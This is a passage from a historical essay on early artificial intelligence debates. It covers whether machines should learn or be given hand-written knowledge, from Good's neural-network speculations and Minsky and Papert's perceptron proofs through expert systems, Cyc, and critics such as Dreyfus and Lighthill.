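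Good was less sure. He had heard that at a symposium in November 1958 Rosenblatt said his new mathematical work replaced his earlier work, and was itself incorrect. That left the experiments, which, as far as Good knew, had not been properly reported. A perceptron seemed able to tell shapes on the left from shapes on the right, and "there was a rumour" that it could tell squares from circles. Good still thought the research worthwhile. He credited Rosenblatt with choosing a good name, attracting publicity and money, and showing mathematicians that there was work for them to do.

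### Good's case for a trained, parallel network

Good made the most ambitious case for learning. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought people would more likely than not build one before the end of the century, and that it would probably contain a very large artificial neural network.

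Good's main reason was the amount of work the brain does at once. The human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections. Good expected computers to become perhaps a million times faster than neurons. Even at that speed, a computer that dealt with one neuron at a time would be 5,000 times too slow to match the cortex, before counting the connections. He concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working simultaneously. He also thought it wasteful to build a large machine and leave most of its parts idle at any given moment.

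Good drew the same conclusion from human memory. He estimated that a person can't learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, which a computer of the 1960s could already store without much difficulty. He was more impressed by how easily people recall the right one, and he doubted that anything but a parallel machine could match this.

Good based his argument for training the network on language. The machine would need to use ordinary language easily, partly so that its teacher could instruct it quickly. If designers translated everything into one exact formal language, they would have to solve all the problems of meaning first. Good believed that a neural network could in effect learn meanings from rewards and punishments, much as a child does. He sketched a learning rule in which each connection had a fixed set of possible strengths. Successful use would give a connection a small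 chance of moving up a step, and long disuse would give it a small chance of moving down. The chances had to be small, or the network would change too quickly to be useful.

Good also liked the idea of starting with random connections. In his 1959 lecture he argued that a large enough random network would contain whatever smaller networks it turned out to need, while a careful designer might leave some of them out. Turing had hoped that the child's brain would have little mechanism for programmers to copy. Good went further and hoped that random connections would supply some of that mechanism.

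He didn't think learning would do everything. In 1959 he guessed that an efficient machine would combine an ordinary computer with partly random networks. The computer would handle the kinds of thinking that people had completely analysed, and the networks would handle the rest. In 1962 his case for networks was only that programming techniques alone might not be enough. He admitted in 1965 that a machine made of reliable parts might not need to work in parallel, because the brain may use many of its neurons to make up for the failures of others.

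Good based none of this on a working system. He reasoned from the brain to the machine, and he called his paper speculative. His figures support parallel hardware better than they support learning, since people could also program a parallel machine by hand. His argument about meaning does favour learning, but it depended on networks being able to learn far more than any perceptron had.

### Minsky and Papert's criticism

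The best-known critic of the perceptron was Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had built a learning network himself in 1951. In a 1962 book, Rosenblatt recommended one of Minsky's surveys for the views of "the loyal opposition". In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines could compute.

The simplest example is exclusive-or. Take the unit with two sensors again, but now ask it to fire when exactly one of them is lit. Call the strengths a and b and the threshold c:

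- With neither sensor lit, the total is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so c is at least 0.
- With only the left sensor lit, it must fire, so a is greater than c.
- With only the right sensor lit, it must fire, so b is greater than c.
- With both lit, it must stay silent, so a + b is no greater than c.

The middle two conditions together imply that a + b is greater than 2c. Since c isn't negative, 2c is at least as large as c, so a + b must be greater than c, which contradicts the last condition. No strengths satisfy all the conditions, so no amount of training can find them.

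Rosenblatt's machines could handle this case because they had association units between the sensors and the response unit. An association unit connected to both sensors can detect when both are lit, and the response unit can then subtract its signal. Minsky and Papert asked how many points of the picture a single association unit would need to be connected to. They proved that deciding whether the number of lit points is odd, which extends exclusive-or to many points, requires at least one association unit connected to every point. On Rosenblatt's Mark I machine, which had 400 light sensors, that unit would have needed 400 connections. They also proved that, for deciding whether a figure is all in one piece, the number of connections required in a single unit grows without limit as the grid gets larger. These results hold for any training procedure that changes only the final layer of connections.

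The proofs in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* didn't cover networks that train several layers. Researchers already knew that such networks could compute exclusive-or, but had no good way to train them, because the perceptron rule couldn't identify which earlier unit had caused a wrong response. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. Some readers mistook the book for a proof against neural networks in general.

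Funding for neural networks soon "dwindled to almost nothing" as a result of the book, according to a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in his 2016 review of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Samuel had pointed out ten years earlier that the available networks were far too small for practical use.

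David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams replied in 1986 with backpropagation. They replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any connection makes a small change in the output. This makes it possible to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error, working back from the output through the layers, and to adjust every connection slightly to reduce the error. Their networks learned exclusive-or and larger versions of the odd-or-even problem by developing useful intermediate units that nobody had designed, which is what Samuel had wanted for his draughts features.

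Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams concluded that Minsky and Papert's "pessimism about learning in multilayer machines was misplaced". Backpropagation had no equivalent of the perceptron's guarantee, since it can get stuck at a set of connection strengths that no small change improves, but this rarely happened in their experiments. Their work refuted the conjecture that training several layers was a dead end, though the 1969 proofs about a single trained layer remained correct. In the 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert objected that the successes were on very small problems and that nobody had shown how much longer training would take on large ones.

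## Researchers who put knowledge and reasoning before learning

Samuel's program learned how much weight to give each feature of a draughts position, but Samuel had to supply the features. Several founders of AI thought this made learning the wrong place to start. They wanted to first work out how a machine could hold knowledge and reason with it. Most of them still expected machines to learn eventually.

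### McCarthy's advice taker

John McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth workshop, argued for putting knowledge and reasoning before learning in a talk at the National Physical Laboratory in November 1958. In the published version, *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), he wrote that he ultimately wanted programs to learn from experience "as effectively as humans do", but he thought existing methods fell far short. Samuel's program could improve its weights because Samuel had anticipated that kind of change. It could never have discovered an abstract idea such as the opposition, the advantage a draughts player gains when the other side has to move next and give ground.

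In theory, a machine could learn anything by generating neural networks or programs at random and trying them out. McCarthy objected that hardly any of them would do anything interesting, and that a small, useful change in behaviour would usually require many simultaneous changes to the network or program. He compared this to altering an animal's blueprint at random, which would usually produce a wart or parts that fail to meet. He argued that a machine could discover an abstraction only if it could represent it simply, and language was the only way he knew to express abstractions. He therefore held that for a program to learn something, "it must first be capable of being told it".

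The advice taker was his proposal for a program that people could improve just by making statements to it, with little or no knowledge of how it worked inside. In his example, he is at his desk at home and wants to go to the airport. The machine's premises, put into English, include these:

- He is at his desk. The desk and the car are at home. Home and the airport are in the county.
- If one thing is at a second, and the second is at a third, then the first is at the third.
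- Home is walkable and the county is drivable.
- A person can walk between any two places in a walkable area. A person in the car can drive it from where it is to anywhere else in a drivable area.
- Going to a place results in being there.
- He wants to be at the airport.

The machine then reasons as follows:

1. The desk and the car are both at home, which is walkable, so he can walk to the car.
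2. If he does, he will be at the car.
3. Home and the airport are both in the county, which is drivable, so from the car he can drive to the airport.
4. Walking to the car and then driving would therefore get him to the airport.
5. He wants to be there, so the machine concludes that he should take the first step and walk to the car.

McCarthy kept the premises general on purpose. Writing a separate sentence for every pair among a hundred places would take 4,950 sentences. People clearly don't remember all of those, so he thought it would be cheating to give them to the machine. With the general rule, someone could tell the machine that the railway station is also in the county, and it could plan a drive there without reprogramming.

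The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel told McCarthy that his paper belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". In *Discussion of the Paper*, Bar-Hillel objected that a taxi might be cheaper and that the premises left out time. His main worry was that a machine with millions of facts in its memory would need to pick out the few that mattered, and he didn't think any program could do this for every problem. McCarthy had only a sketch of a solution, in which the machine files general rules under the kind of goal they serve and looks them up there. Bar-Hillel also thought the difficulty lay in the complexity of practical problems. McCarthy agreed that these problems would need a more complex model, but he thought the conceptual difficulties already appeared in the simple one, and that adding complexity would be easy once researchers had solved them.

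McCarthy and Minsky were also developing Lisp, a programming language for the advice taker, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Lisp became one of the main languages of AI research for decades, but the advice taker remained a proposal.

McCarthy meant that a machine can learn only what people could state to it in sentences. Trained neural networks are a counterexample, because they now recognise faces using millions of connection strengths that nobody can put into words. A weaker version of his principle, that a machine can't learn what it has no way of representing, is hard to dispute.

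### Search guided by rules of thumb

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon also used explicit symbols, but they were more interested in how a thinker chooses what to try next. A machine that can check a proposed answer can in principle solve a problem by trying every possibility, but there can be too many to try. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky put the number for chess at about 10^120 and said that a computer made from all the particles in the galaxy would still take impossibly long.

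Simon explained the alternative with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. There are 10^20 combinations, so a burglar trying them one by one would need 5 × 10^19 attempts on average. If each dial clicks faintly when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can set each dial separately in about 50 attempts, or 500 in all. A rule of thumb that narrows a search in this way is called a heuristic. Most heuristics are less reliable than the click and sometimes lead away from the answer.

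In 1956 Newell, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw had a program, the Logic Theorist, that searched for proofs in this selective way. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, compared the current situation with the goal, looked for an action that reduced the difference, and treated any obstacle to that action as a new problem. Newell and Simon gave the example of a parent taking a child to nursery school. The difference is the distance to the school, which a car can reduce. If the car won't start because it needs a new battery, getting a battery becomes the next goal.

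They regarded this as a theory of human intelligence as well as a programming method. They asked students to think aloud while solving logic problems and found that the program took many of the same steps. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein described the comparison of mind and computer as a metaphor, Simon objected that programs which simulate human thought are psychological theories. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Newell and Simon proposed that a system which manipulates symbols has everything it needs for general intelligence and uses this intelligence to solve problems by heuristic search.

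If the theory was right, a researcher could study intelligence in almost any task. According to a 1983 book that Muehlhauser quotes, many early researchers believed that the same principles lay behind great chess and all intelligent behaviour. In 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would be chess champion within ten years.

The General Problem Solver's search method was general, but people still had to do much of the thinking beforehand by describing each problem in symbols, listing the differences that mattered and saying which actions reduced them.

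### Credit for a win

Minsky's survey divided AI into five problems: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. He expected an intelligent machine to need many different mechanisms, including learning, and he described quite precisely what simple forms of learning could do.

He described a machine that has to turn left or right and a trainer who wants it to turn right. If p is the probability that it turns right, a reward changes p to θp + (1 − θ), where θ is a number between 0 and 1, and a punishment changes it to θp. If θ is 0.9 and p starts at 0.5, one reward raises p to 0.55 and a second raises it to 0.595. A lower θ makes the machine learn faster but also lets a few misleading results throw it off. The trainer only has to recognise success and doesn't need to know how to solve the problem.

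Minsky showed that such a machine calculates an average of its past results, giving more weight to recent ones. This is useful if the same situations keep coming up, but he thought simple learning systems "cannot cope with any significant novelty". To benefit from experience in a new situation, a machine has to recognise what that situation has in common with old ones. He doubted that randomly connected networks like Rosenblatt's would find the right features by chance, and thought they could probably never learn to recognise figures made of two separate parts.

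He also doubted that a machine could solve hard problems by making small adjustments and keeping the ones that helped. In many such problems, a small change makes either no difference or a very large one, so the machine has to search with no indication of which direction is better. McCarthy had run into much the same difficulty with his blueprints.

Even when a machine succeeds, it may not be clear why. Suppose a program plays thirty-nine good moves in a game but loses because of one blunder. If the trainer punishes it at the end, the simple rule makes it less likely to repeat any of the forty moves. Minsky called the difficulty of dividing credit for a result among the many decisions that led to it the credit-assignment problem. Turing's point that a reward gives a pupil little information applies here too, since a win or a loss carries at most one bit for all forty moves. In 1955, Newell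 had doubted that the result of a whole game contained enough information for a machine to learn anything in the time available.

Credit assignment was a serious obstacle to learning in 1961, but better methods could reduce it. Minsky suggested rewarding the machine for reaching intermediate goals and giving it easier problems first. Samuel's program already partly solved the problem by learning from every turn, without waiting for the end of the game. Backpropagation later dealt with another version of the problem, in networks with several layers.

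### Expert systems and the knowledge principle

Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, came to think that researchers put too much emphasis on heuristic search. In 1965 he and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began work at Stanford on DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. It improved mainly when chemists added more knowledge of chemistry, and its search method mattered much less.

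Feigenbaum and Douglas Lenat later called this the knowledge principle. They held that a system performs at a high level mainly because of the specific knowledge it can apply to a task. On this view, a machine needs to know a great deal about the field it works in, whereas Newell and Simon had looked for a method that would work in every field.

The best-known expert system, MYCIN, advised doctors on serious infections. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford developed it in the 1970s, and it had about 500 rules. Here is one of them, slightly simplified:

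- If the organism's stain is gram-positive, its shape is round and it grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus.

MYCIN worked backwards from conclusions to conditions. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that drew conclusions about identity, then tried to establish their conditions by using other rules or asking the doctor. Suppose the doctor is certain about the stain and the shape but only 0.8 sure about the chains. MYCIN takes the lowest of the three values, 0.8, and multiplies it by the rule's strength of 0.7, which gives 0.56. If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a strength of 0.4, MYCIN adds 0.4 of the remaining distance to certainty, which is 0.44. The total becomes 0.56 + 0.4 × 0.44, or about 0.74.

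Because people had written the rules, MYCIN could display the ones it was using when a doctor asked for its reasons. Its advice also did well in a 1979 evaluation, in which eight specialists judged treatments for ten cases of meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They rated MYCIN's treatments acceptable 65 per cent of the time, compared with 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. Hospitals never adopted it for routine use, but companies took up the method. According to figures quoted by Muehlhauser, by 1986 a program that configured computer orders was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year, and in 1988 the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development.

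Getting the rules out of the experts was slow. Scott (1983), in *Learning*, described the usual procedure, in which a programmer, called a knowledge engineer, questions a specialist and tries to turn the answers into rules. The process takes a lot of work, and specialists often can't say why they considered one possibility and ignored another. Feigenbaum himself called acquiring knowledge the bottleneck in building expert systems.

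### Why should machines learn?

If entering knowledge was so laborious, learning might seem the obvious remedy. Simon questioned this in "Why Should Machines Learn?", his chapter in a 1983 collection of research on machine learning. His argument can be set out like this:

1. People learn slowly, and it can take years to pass expertise from one person to another.
2. They have no choice, because nobody can copy knowledge directly from one brain to another.
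3. Computers can copy a program in moments, so only one machine has to acquire the knowledge in the first place.
4. Programmers can put the knowledge into that machine directly.
5. So there isn't much point in giving computers the slow human way of learning.

Simon allowed several exceptions. He wanted more research into human learning, including why it takes so long, and programs that simulate it would have to learn. Peter Norvig's *Review of Machine Learning* adds that he also called for work on natural language and on learning by discovery, where there may be no existing knowledge for a programmer to enter. Scott mentions one more exception, for systems so complex that people can't practically modify them by hand even if they know what to add. Together, these exceptions cover a large part of what Turing's machine would have needed, since it had to converse.

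The fourth premise is the weakest. As Scott pointed out, Simon assumed that "just programming" the knowledge would be easier than having a machine learn it. A chess grandmaster can't supply a procedure that reproduces his play. Teachers can still teach such skills because their students work through problems and form useful concepts that the teachers couldn't have stated. If the teachers could state those concepts, Scott argued, writing a program that writes programs would be as easy as teaching an introductory programming course.

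The third premise, about copying, helps the case for learning. If one machine takes twenty years to learn a skill and its owner makes a thousand copies, the learning time averages about a week per machine. Scott agreed with Simon that designers should give a machine as much knowledge as they can at the start, and he admitted that a machine might learn as slowly as a person. But a person or machine has to produce the knowledge before anyone can copy it.

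Samuel (1983) took the opposite view to Simon's when he addressed AI researchers the same year. In *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, he called learning "the central problem of AI research" and blamed its neglect for the field's disappointing progress. He quoted a standard handbook's remark that learning was "not noticeable in AI systems". He thought learning was neglected partly because graduate students did much of the research and chose topics they could finish quickly. Because few people had worked on learning, the success of hand-written systems up to then was weak evidence against it.

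### Cyc

Lenat had started with a program that made discoveries on its own. His Automated Mathematician began with simple concepts, altered and combined them, and kept the results that looked interesting. According to *Machinery of the Mind*, it arrived at addition, multiplication and prime numbers after running for several nights. It then largely stopped finding interesting concepts. Lenat later concluded that it had done well partly because small changes to a short Lisp program often produce another meaningful piece of mathematics. He decided that a machine needed to know far more before it could go on learning.

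Expert systems had a similar weakness outside their own subjects. Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose measles when given a description of a rusty car. They thought such programs lacked the everyday knowledge that people fall back on, which textbooks leave out because every reader already has it.

In 1984 Lenat began the Cyc project to write this knowledge down. He worked at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a consortium American companies had formed in response to Japan's plan to build intelligent computers. He planned for his staff to enter common sense by hand first, as statements in a logical language. Once Cyc knew enough to make sense of ordinary text, it would learn mostly by reading, while people answered its questions. Eventually it would do research and discover things nobody knew. Lenat and Feigenbaum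 argued that people learn most easily at the edge of what they already know, so a machine with very little knowledge would learn very slowly.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. He expected Cyc's own reading to take over from hand entry in the mid-1990s. By 1995 he reported that his staff had put in about a hundred person-years and entered about a million statements covering some 100,000 concepts. That was four times as many statements as the rules he had estimated, for less than a third of the labour, although he may not have been counting the same thing both times. People were still entering most of the knowledge by hand. In 1994 the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt took a list of everyday questions to a demonstration and could see no obvious relation between them and what had been entered into Cyc.

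Lenat moved the project to a new company, Cycorp, which found customers in government and business and kept adding to the system. By 2017 Cyc held about 25 million statements, and its developers had spent more than 1,000 person-years on it. That is over a third of the 2,700 person-years that Turing's estimate implies for writing a program for the imitation game by hand.

Cyc never reached the point where it could learn mainly by reading. Lenat had no independent way of calculating how much knowledge that would take, so Cyc's supporters can still argue that it needs more. But his estimates of how many rules it would need and when it would get there were far too optimistic. Lenat worked on Cyc until he died in 2023. In one of his last papers, written with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, he proposed combining it with large language models, which had learned from text without a store of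 hand-written common sense.

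## Critics who doubted both approaches

While AI researchers argued over whether to teach machines or write out their knowledge by hand, other scientists and philosophers doubted that either method would produce a thinking machine. Some of their objections apply to any computer and others only if people have to state the rules, but the critics seldom distinguished between the two.

### The reception of Turing's 1948 report

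Sir Charles Darwin, a physicist and grandson of the naturalist, directed the National Physical Laboratory while Turing worked there. At first he was sympathetic. In July 1947 he wrote in a letter that Turing wanted a year in Cambridge to find out how much of the work of the higher parts of the brain a machine could do, and whether one could "learn by experience". The result was *Intelligent Machinery*, the report that introduced unorganised machines. Turing was nervous about it, and his friend Donald Michie remembered him calling it "a bit thin for a year's time off".

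Darwin called the report a "schoolboy's essay" and "not suitable for publication", according to Copeland, who cites an interview with Robin Gandy and the minutes of the Laboratory's executive committee. Neither remark contains an argument against learning machines. Darwin had another reason to be annoyed, because Turing had just left for Manchester despite what Darwin considered a gentleman's agreement to return to the Laboratory for at least two years. The report was first published in 1968, fourteen years after Turing's death, so Rosenblatt and the other early builders of learning networks probably worked without it.

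### Hartree and Lady Lovelace's objection

The physicist and computer pioneer Douglas Hartree disliked the phrase "electronic brain". In November 1946 he wrote to The Times that the new machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". In a book of 1949 he supported the point with a remark that Ada Lovelace had made in the 1840s about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer: "It can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." As an argument against machine intelligence, it goes like this:

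1. A computer does only what its instructions order it to do.
2. People can write instructions only for things they know how to do.
3. So a computer can do only what people already know how to do.
4. Intelligence requires originating something new.
5. So a computer can't be intelligent.

Turing answered an early version of this objection, that machines can only do what they are instructed to do, in a lecture in February 1947. He agreed that a machine that does anything else has made a mistake. But he asked his audience to imagine instructions that could modify themselves. After a while they might have changed beyond recognition, and the machine might be getting the results its makers wanted by a much more efficient method that none of them had foreseen. He compared it to a pupil who learns much from a teacher and adds even more through his own efforts, and he thought people would then have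 to call the machine intelligent.

Given this reply, the third step no longer follows from the second, because the programmers have to know how to make the machine learn but not what it will end up doing. Samuel's work on draughts later supported the point. Turing also questioned the fourth step in 1950, asking how anyone could be certain that his own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching.

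Turing's reply doesn't prove that any particular learning method will lead to intelligence, and the self-modifying machine he described in 1947 was imaginary. Learning is also not the only way to answer the objection. A hand-written program can do things its author did not expect, because nobody sees all the consequences of a set of rules at once. Turing said machines often surprised him, though he admitted this was largely because he did his calculations hastily. Surprise alone is weak evidence of originality, since rolls of dice can also surprise people.

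The objection still counts against hand-written programs when nobody can describe a skill step by step, but not against a machine that learns the skill from examples. In his talk to the '51 Society, Turing (1951) said that education would in practice be essential for producing a reasonably intelligent machine in a reasonably short time, which is a stronger claim than any in the 1950 paper.

Hartree was more open-minded than his letter to The Times suggests. Turing's 1950 paper quotes him as adding that it might be possible to build electronic equipment that would "think for itself" or learn, and that whether it was possible was a "stimulating and exciting question". Turing wrote that he thoroughly agreed.

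Maurice Wilkes, who led the team that built EDSAC at Cambridge, also considered learning programs in "Can Machines Think?", an article for The Spectator in August 1951. He distinguished programs that learn one kind of thing from a general learning program, which an operator could teach whatever he liked. Oettinger's shopping program, which ran on EDSAC, learned only one kind of thing, and nobody had written a general learning program.

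### Jefferson and Polanyi

Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester neurosurgeon, gave the best-known lecture against thinking machines in June 1949, published in the British Medical Journal as *The Mind of Mechanical Man* (Jefferson, 1949). He would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto from its own thoughts and feelings, not "by the chance fall of symbols".

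Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, Jefferson's argument means you can be sure a machine thinks only by being the machine, and the same would be true of other people. He expected Jefferson to prefer an oral examination. In Turing's example, an examiner asks a sonnet-writing machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in its first line. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call the machine "an easy contrivance" if it kept answering this well.

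Jefferson's demand that a machine have feelings applies equally to machines that people teach and machines they program by hand. But it gives no reason to expect either kind to do badly in the imitation game. Jefferson could still refuse to say that a machine thought even if it fooled every interrogator.

He also argued that nerve impulses are partly chemical and depend on continuously varying quantities, which a digital computer doesn't have. Turing answered with the example of the differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and is slightly inaccurate. If an interrogator asked for the value of π, a digital computer could imitate the analyser by choosing at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 coming up 55 per cent of the time. The interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two apart. The example shows that a digital computer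 can imitate a continuous machine in a simple case, though a brain is much harder to imitate.

Michael Polanyi based one of his objections on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent logical system powerful enough for arithmetic contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. He argued at the Manchester seminar in October 1949 that people could therefore do things that machines could not. The limit applies whether people wrote the system's rules or a machine learned them. But Turing had already answered in 1947 that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". Mathematicians make blunders when they try new methods, and he thought it fair to allow machines the same. In 1950 he added that nobody had proved that the human intellect was free of such limits.

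Polanyi's point about informal rules was more damaging to hand-written programs. Turing agreed that people could not write rules of conduct for every situation. A driver might have a rule to stop at a red traffic light and go at a green one, but a fault could make both appear together. Stopping is probably safest, but it may cause another problem later.

However, Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature as applied to a human body, such as "if you pinch a man he will squeak". Even if there are no complete rules of conduct, there might be complete laws of behaviour, so people may still be a kind of machine. This defends the possibility of a thinking machine, but it doesn't help a programmer who has only rules of conduct to work with.

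### From chess to conversation

Gonçalves argues, largely from the order of events, that Polanyi and Jefferson moved Turing from chess to conversation. In a computer design of February 1946, Turing asked whether the machine could play chess, and his 1948 report included a chess-based version of the imitation game. Polanyi dismissed chess at the October seminar. Probably around Christmas, Turing read the copy of Jefferson's lecture that Jefferson had given him. He marked a passage about Descartes's view that a parrot repeats what it has been taught and never uses words to express its own thoughts. Turing's next version of the game used conversation instead of chess.

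Gonçalves also traces the human competitor in Turing's 1950 game to Jefferson. The neurophysiologist Grey Walter had built mechanical tortoises that responded to light, and Jefferson imagined that a real tortoise would soon find one "a puzzling companion". In the game, a real person similarly sits beside the machine and can expose it. Turing left this competitor out of his 1948, 1951 and 1952 versions.

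The dates fit, and the pencil marks are good evidence that Turing noticed the passage. But he never explained why he switched, and he had already considered languages in 1948, before either critic spoke. He also kept recommending chess as one of two places to start. His critics probably influenced how he wanted to judge a machine more than how he wanted to build it.

The switch made the test much harder for hand-written programs. People can state the rules of chess in a few pages, but they can't do the same for good conversation. In his 2025 article, Gonçalves observes that machines eventually mastered language by deriving meaning from patterns of use. The critics had chosen a task that favoured learning, although they had meant to choose one that no machine could do.

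### Doubts about the first AI programs

By the 1960s critics had working programs to judge. Mortimer Taube, an American librarian, argued in a 1961 book that translation requires intuition, which computers can't have. Muehlhauser found the book unpersuasive, partly because Taube seemed to argue that machine learning was impossible while admitting that some programs learned to play games.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, had more specific doubts. In 1961 he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which each function is spread over many components. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances from heuristic programming within ten or twenty years, but nothing spectacular from simulated neural networks in that time unless there was a breakthrough in the study of the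 brain. The simulated networks had at most a few thousand neurons, while he estimated that the brain had about ten billion, and nobody would have known how to connect that many. His timing was about right for networks, since backpropagation became popular in 1986, but that breakthrough came mainly from mathematics.

### Dreyfus on skill and rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed case against early AI, in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", and a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*. He thought that work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had in each case begun with quick success and then run into unexpected difficulty. Researchers treated the early success as a step towards general intelligence, which Dreyfus compared to saying that the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards reaching the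 moon.

Dreyfus mainly argued that skilled people don't work by following rules. Newell and Simon had recorded a chess player thinking aloud, and Dreyfus noticed that the player mentioned an undefended rook before he began calculating moves. Dreyfus thought the player had noticed the rook through his sense of the whole position. A program would have to find it by examining pieces and moves according to its instructions. Newell and Simon could answer that the player's brain might have done the same thing too quickly for him to notice. Dreyfus objected that they had no evidence for this hidden search and had assumed that the brain works like their programs.

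He also argued that no list of rules could be complete. To apply a rule in a particular situation, a program needs a second rule for deciding when the first is relevant, and then a third for applying the second. At some point a person just sees what the situation requires. Turing's traffic light example and Bar-Hillel's question about how the advice taker would pick out the relevant facts raised the same difficulty.

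In the book, Dreyfus pointed out that a scientist may describe something with a formula that the thing itself doesn't use. Planets, for example, don't solve equations to stay in orbit. This point is close to Turing's distinction between laws and rules, but it doesn't show that machines will fail. An engineer can use a formula for balancing a bicycle to build a robot that rides one, even if no human cyclist knows the formula. Similarly, a chess program can beat a master by a method the master would never use. Dreyfus lost to a chess program called Mac Hack in 1967.

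These arguments mostly apply to programs whose rules people have to state. Dreyfus made another argument that also applies to machine learning. He held that people know what is relevant because they have bodies, needs and a culture, which a computer would lack whether it was taught by examples or programmed by hand.

### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to survey AI and published his report in 1973. He expected automation for particular purposes and computer models of the nervous system to be useful. He was much less hopeful about the work that was supposed to connect the two, especially work on general-purpose robots. He wrote that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised".

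Lighthill blamed much of the disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. A program with 1,000 facts can choose three of them in about 166 million ways, and one with 10,000 facts has about a thousand times as many choices. He thought programs did well only when people had supplied detailed knowledge of the subject to narrow the search.

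Michie, who by then led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, replied in print and in a televised debate at the Royal Institution, where McCarthy joined him. They argued that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that much of their work went into finding ways to control it. Michie also showed Freddy, an Edinburgh robot that could pick toy parts out of a heap and assemble them.

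Both sides were partly right, because a good heuristic makes larger problems practical but doesn't stop the number of possible plans from growing rapidly as plans get longer. If a plan has twenty steps with ten options at each, there are 10^20 possible plans. A heuristic that leaves two options at each step reduces this to about a million, but a forty-step plan would still have about a trillion possibilities.

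Lighthill's objection about combinatorial explosion applied to learning too, since he had in mind systems that organise their own knowledge. In 1961 Michie had built a machine from about 300 matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for one position and held coloured beads for the possible moves, and Michie added or removed beads after each game. Such a machine has to learn every position separately, which would be hopeless for chess. But Samuel's program scored every position with the same few weights, including positions it had never seen. Combinatorial explosion rules out learning case by case in large problems, but not learning that generalises.

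According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government relied on Lighthill's report when it ended support for AI research in all but two universities. It restored the funding in the 1980s in response to a later government report, the Alvey report.

### Second thoughts about neural networks

Hubert Dreyfus returned to the subject in "Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain" (1988), written with his brother Stuart, an engineer at Berkeley. They were more hopeful about neural networks than about symbolic AI, because a trained network could recognise a situation without anyone first stating the features or rules that defined it. Hubert's main objection to hand-written programs therefore didn't apply to neural networks.

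The Dreyfuses still doubted that networks would generalise as people do. Suppose a network is trained to output yes for a red square and no for a blue circle. Either answer would then fit a blue square, because the examples don't show whether colour or shape matters. The designers can build in a preference, but then they have done part of the generalising themselves. The Dreyfuses thought a network might require human needs, emotions and something like a human body to judge similarity as people do. They concluded that neural networks, like symbolic programs, had a very long way to go.

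This is a real objection to learning, since no set of examples settles every new case. The requirement for a body now looks too strong, at least for conversation, which large language models do well without one. However, they learn from text by people who have bodies and needs, so they may pick up some of the human sense of relevance indirectly.

### How well Dreyfus's predictions held up

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) assessed Dreyfus's 1965 paper as a set of forecasts. It gave no numerical score, but judged the forecasts remarkably accurate for an outsider with no background in AI. Dreyfus had correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade and that good chess programs were a long way off. He had also seen how much trouble ambiguity and context would cause in processing language, and how much people rely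 on unconscious processes to recognise objects.

Armstrong and colleagues thought Dreyfus's worst mistake was to push these points too far. He wrote that "the boundary may be near" for computers and that researchers should in the long run think about "non-digital automata". He did not foresee that researchers would find new methods for digital computers. By 2014 computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and win the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, which relies on ambiguous clues. Armstrong and colleagues also warned against trusting outsiders in general, because most of their predictions turn out wrong. They had picked Dreyfus's paper because it was famous, so its success is weak evidence of how often critics are right.

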